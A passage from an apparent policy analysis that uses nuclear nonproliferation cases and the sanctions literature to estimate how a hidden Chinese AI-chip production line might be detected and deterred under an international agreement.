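| China, hacking, 2015 | Sanctions avoided | Theft, by the US account | Unclear | US tariffs from 2018 |

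The three hidden enrichment programmes ran for about 9, 5 and 17 years before outsiders found them. Three discoveries in a combined 31 years imply a yearly chance of detection of roughly 9.7%. That is close to the 10% used in the earlier examples, but with only three cases the 95% range is about 2% to 23%. If the count for Iran starts with the large plant at Natanz, the estimate rises to about 19%, which fits the expectation that big projects are easier to find. Any programme that nobody ever found would lower the estimate.

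Those three discoveries came from a lost war, from purchasing records and other intelligence, and from an opposition group with informants, not from routine visits to declared sites. China's missile exports were discovered faster, probably because the goods had to leave China for a country that American intelligence was watching. Ungoverned chips could stay in China, so the enrichment cases are the better guide to how long a secret production line might go undetected.

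None of the three countries could hurt the United States economically as China can, and Washington was willing to use or threaten force against all of them. Washington would therefore have less power to punish China. But Iraq and North Korea were pursuing a weapon that could protect their governments, and a few thousand chips would not protect China's, so China might have less reason to accept a large loss to keep cheating.

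The 2015 Iran deal is the strongest evidence that declared supply chains, a purchasing channel and automatic penalties can work together. It is also the clearest case of benefits ending while inspectors were still reporting that the other side was complying. Because China took part in the deal and saw how it ended, its officials would have reason to ask for benefits early, which would weaken deterrence, or to keep some chips outside the agreement as insurance.

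### Statistics on sanctions and inducements

Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, studied a worldwide sample from 1950 to 2000 and found that sanctions rarely stopped nuclear weapons programmes already under way. But after the United States wrote the threat of sanctions into law in the late 1970s, countries that depended on the United States became less likely to start a programme. Because the threat deterred governments with much to lose, most of the sanctions Washington imposed fell on those with little to lose, and failed.

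For chips, this suggests that an inducement is more likely to prevent a hidden production line than to close one, and that it should be in place before China invests in a line. The effect would probably be weaker than in South Korea and Taiwan, two cases that Miller examined in detail, because China is much less dependent on the United States than they were when they gave up their nuclear weapons programmes.

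Treaties pose a similar problem, because governments that never wanted a bomb are the most likely to promise not to build one. *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (Fuhrmann and Lupu 2016) tries to correct for this by estimating how inclined each government was to join treaties in general, and still finds that NPT members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This partly answers the objection that treaties only record what states would have done anyway, but a government's general willingness to join treaties may not reflect how much it wants a particular weapon.

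Offers of benefits are harder to study. *Empirical Trends in Sanctions and Positive Inducements in Nonproliferation* (Reynolds and Wan, 2012) compiles data on both sanctions and offers, but few countries have faced serious pressure over nuclear weapons. Washington also tends to make its largest offers to the governments it trusts least. A simple comparison could therefore make offers look useless or even harmful when they helped.

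All such data omit undiscovered cheating, which can reverse a result. Suppose 40% of states cheat when they receive no benefits and 20% cheat when they receive them, but the deals with benefits have better inspections. If observers discover 30% of the cheating in the first group and 80% in the second, the data will show violations by 12% of states without benefits and 16% of states with them. A researcher would conclude that the benefits had increased cheating, when in fact they had halved it.
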